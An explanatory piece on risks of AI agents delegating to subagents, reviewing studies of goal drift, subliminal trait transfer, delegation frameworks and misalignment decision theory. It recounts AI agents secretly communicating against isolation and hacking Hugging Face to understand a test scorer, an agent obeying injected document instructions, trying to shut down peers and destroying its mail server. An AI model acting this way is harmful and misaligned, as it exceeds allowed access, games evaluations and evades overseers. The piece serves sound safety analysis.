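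Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. The clearest case was GPT-5-mini, which kept to its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that it had to use the entire budget, including shares the fund already held. For most other models, the clearer wording helped a little or made no difference.

A parent also can't always redirect a subagent by rewriting its instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude usually switched when it reasoned first. A parent that changes a negotiator's instructions partway through a job should therefore check that the negotiator's behaviour has changed too.

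Obedience to the system prompt was highest in the two most reliable models but poorly predicted the reliability of the rest. When the system prompt and a user's message gave contradictory goals, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had inherited drift easily. The Gemini models had handled the edited prompt well but usually obeyed the user in this test.

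Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency department, where they had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths in the queue and messages asking for the sickest patients to go first put pressure on the agents to abandon that goal. Most models recovered from inherited drift much better than in the stock-trading test, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. These experiments measure only whether an agent keeps its assigned goal, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest.

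The researchers used only a few inherited records, all from one weak model, and the agents always chose between two goals. The results don't show that the models' underlying goals changed, since they may simply have continued a pattern in the text. Either way, the parent agent ends up with a subagent pursuing the wrong goal. The parent might prevent this by giving each new subagent the original goal and a list of checked facts instead of its predecessor's full record. The subagent would lose some useful detail, but it would no longer see 30 steps of bad examples.

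### Traits that pass through training data

Clearing the context doesn't help if the parent trains new subagents on the work of old ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain sequence of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the fine-tuning.

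Harmful traits spread in the same way. In another experiment, the "teacher" had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it wrote. A "student" trained on the remaining sequences still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

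The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning that just any reader could pick up. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher did, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's parameters, and will generally bring it closer. Imitating the teacher on one subject therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher on others.

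Models that only read the numbers in a prompt didn't acquire the trait, so ordinary delegation between subagents shouldn't spread traits by this route. The risk arises when a parent fine-tunes its next generation of negotiators on the best transcripts from the last one. The parent could remove every dishonest message from the transcripts and still pass on some of the tendency toward dishonesty. Using transcripts from a different base model would reduce the risk. Testing the new negotiators' behaviour would also help, but only for the traits the tests cover.

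### Proposals for safer delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for handing tasks from one agent to another. They borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's models mostly comply unless a request breaks a clear rule, so when A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can reach C unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is too ambiguous and to challenge it or ask a person. This would address the failures to ask for clarification that Cemri and colleagues recorded. But an agent that questioned everything would be nearly useless, and people who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them.

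Tomašev and colleagues also propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which an agent delegates a task only if it can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing the task until it can. The purchasing system would replace "get a good deal on steel" with "obtain written quotes from five named suppliers by Friday". This should work well for tasks with clear results. But no list of checkable tasks is equivalent to judging whether a supplier is honest, and the whole task can fail even if every part passes its check. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that someone can divide a harmful plan into pieces that each look innocent.

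When A can't observe C directly, B would check C's work and send A a signed report. A would then need much less monitoring, because it would have to judge only how well B checks. However, a signature proves only who wrote the report, and B may share C's mistakes if both run on the same model.

Permissions would shrink at each step, like the tokens an A-corp issues, and a sudden sign of trouble would cancel them down the whole chain. The proposal also includes *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens below it or stop and ask for new authority. A parent would benefit mainly from the requirement to stop and ask, because liability may deter a company but means little to a subagent that runs for ten minutes and owns nothing.

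Tomašev and colleagues designed much of this for markets in which agents from different owners bid for work. A parent doesn't need auctions or deposits to control its own subagents. The framework is also a proposal, with no experiments to show how much its measures would help.

### When an imperfectly aligned subagent is worth using

No current method guarantees that a subagent will keep its goal, so a parent has to decide how much misalignment it can accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bases this decision on how accurate the subagent's beliefs are, how well its values match the parent's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

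One of their examples can be adapted to the purchasing system. Suppose a contract will lose $5,000, gain $3,000 or gain $8,000, with equal probability. On its own, the parent would accept every such contract and gain $2,000 on average. A negotiator can learn one outcome that won't happen. If it shared the parent's values, it would refuse a contract only after ruling out the $8,000 gain, because the remaining outcomes average a loss of $1,000. The average gain over all contracts would rise to $2,333.

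Now suppose the negotiator's values differ from the parent's. Half the time it values a contract at $4,000 more than the parent does, perhaps because it gets credit for closing deals, and accepts every contract. The other half of the time it values a contract at $3,000 less and accepts only those that can't lose money. The average gain falls to $1,917, so the parent would do slightly better to decide for itself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they add up the misaligned agent's gains incorrectly.

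Greater reach can reverse this. If the same negotiator could get terms worth $500 more on every contract, it would make the same choices, but the average gain would be $2,250.

| Who decides | Average gain per contract |
|---|---|
| The parent alone | $2,000 |
| A better-informed negotiator with the parent's values | $2,333 |
| A better-informed but misaligned negotiator | $1,917 |
| The same misaligned negotiator with terms $500 better | $2,250 |

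The misaligned negotiator is now worth using, but its advantage is only $250 a contract. A subagent with more reach also has access to worse options. If each contract it handled carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $300,000 loss that the parent would never have risked, the expected cost of $300 would wipe out that advantage. A firm limit on contract size could restore it. In this example, restricting what the negotiator can do is worth more than modestly improving its values.

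Herrmann and colleagues prove that much stronger conditions apply if the parent is to delegate every possible decision. Even with identical values, it must *totally trust* the subagent's beliefs:

E(X | the subagent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

This has to hold for every quantity X and threshold t. For instance, whenever the parent learns that the subagent expects a profit of at least $1 million, the parent must expect at least $1 million too. If their values may differ, the parent would have to agree with the subagent's preferences between actions after learning exactly what the subagent believes and wants. Few subagents would meet this standard, and most don't need to. The standard is much closer to what an AI would require of a successor taking over completely.

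The model needs careful use, as another of its examples shows. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay a risk-averse agent, Bob, a $50 fee to choose which gambles she should take. But his choices earn her only about $23 a gamble before the fee, so she would lose money by hiring him. Without him, she would take no gambles and lose nothing.

The parent also needs a rough estimate of how misaligned a subagent is before it can do any of these calculations. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that it could get one by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with its own, which makes sense for small orders. They accept that trial and error works poorly when a single mistake could do serious damage.

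### A goal that spread among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, a goal that no person had assigned spread through a large group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing the agents' computer security skills, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

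METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Each agent could therefore have seen the attack as a way to do better at its own task, which may help explain why so many took part. If so, the agents could adopt the new goal without abandoning their assigned one, and a parent agent that asked what they were trying to achieve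 might have received an acceptable answer.

Investigators could learn this much because the agents wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without doing so, which would make a similar incident harder to reconstruct and harder for a parent agent to notice as it happened.

These agents are imperfect evidence about a parent's subagents because they were taking a test, with no parent agent coordinating them to do different parts of one job. The purchasing system would know what it had asked each negotiator to do and would expect results from all of them, so it would have a good chance of noticing if 700 negotiators started doing something else. It could also replace their instructions or stop them.

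Agents that work separately also fail in different ways from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures they found don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, which together made up 18.5 per cent of Cemri's total. The 2026 paper's taxonomy includes failures that matter more between separate agents, such as distorting the scope of a delegated task or colluding against the rules they work under.

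The incident does carry over in one respect, which is that the agents communicated even though the people who ran the test had intended to keep them apart. A parent may likewise plan for each of its 1,000 subagents to exchange messages with only ten others, and calculate its risks from the 5,000 links it allowed. Those calculations will be wrong if the subagents have found another way to communicate. The parent should therefore look for unexpected contact, for example by checking whether any subagent knows something it could only have learned directly from one it has no permitted link to.

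### Two weeks on a shared server

A smaller experiment shows in more detail how agents acquire goals from people and from one another. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, stored memories and the ability to run programs, and put them on a live chat server for two weeks. The agents had several owners. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to mislead them. The paper reports ten kinds of vulnerability and six cases in which agents behaved safely. The researchers were looking for interesting cases, so these counts don't show how often either would happen in normal use.

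In one case, an agent called Ash helped a user write a set of rules in an online document. The user later added harmful instructions to the document, and Ash followed them, tried to shut down other agents, and sent them the altered rules. Shapira and colleagues think a better model alone wouldn't solve this kind of problem, because the agent relies on a document that someone else can change. A parent that keeps its subagents' instructions in a shared file has the same weakness unless it controls who can edit the file.

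Ash also caused harm by pursuing a reasonable goal with terrible judgement. When a researcher asked it to keep a secret from its owner, it recognised the conflict between them and destroyed its own mail server to protect the secret. Delegating the right goal wouldn't have prevented this, but denying Ash permission to delete the server would have.

The agents often had trouble working out whose instructions to follow. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents decided who had authority based on the conversation, so a confident or persistent stranger could take over as owner. A parent can reduce this problem by sending its orders through a channel that nobody else can use and having software, rather than the subagent, verify their source.

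The agents also protected one another. Doug and Mira, the two that ran on Claude, had the same owner but worked in separate environments. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them. It explained the danger to Mira, and they agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to cooperate this way. If their owner had blocked messages between them, Mira would have had to recognise the danger alone.
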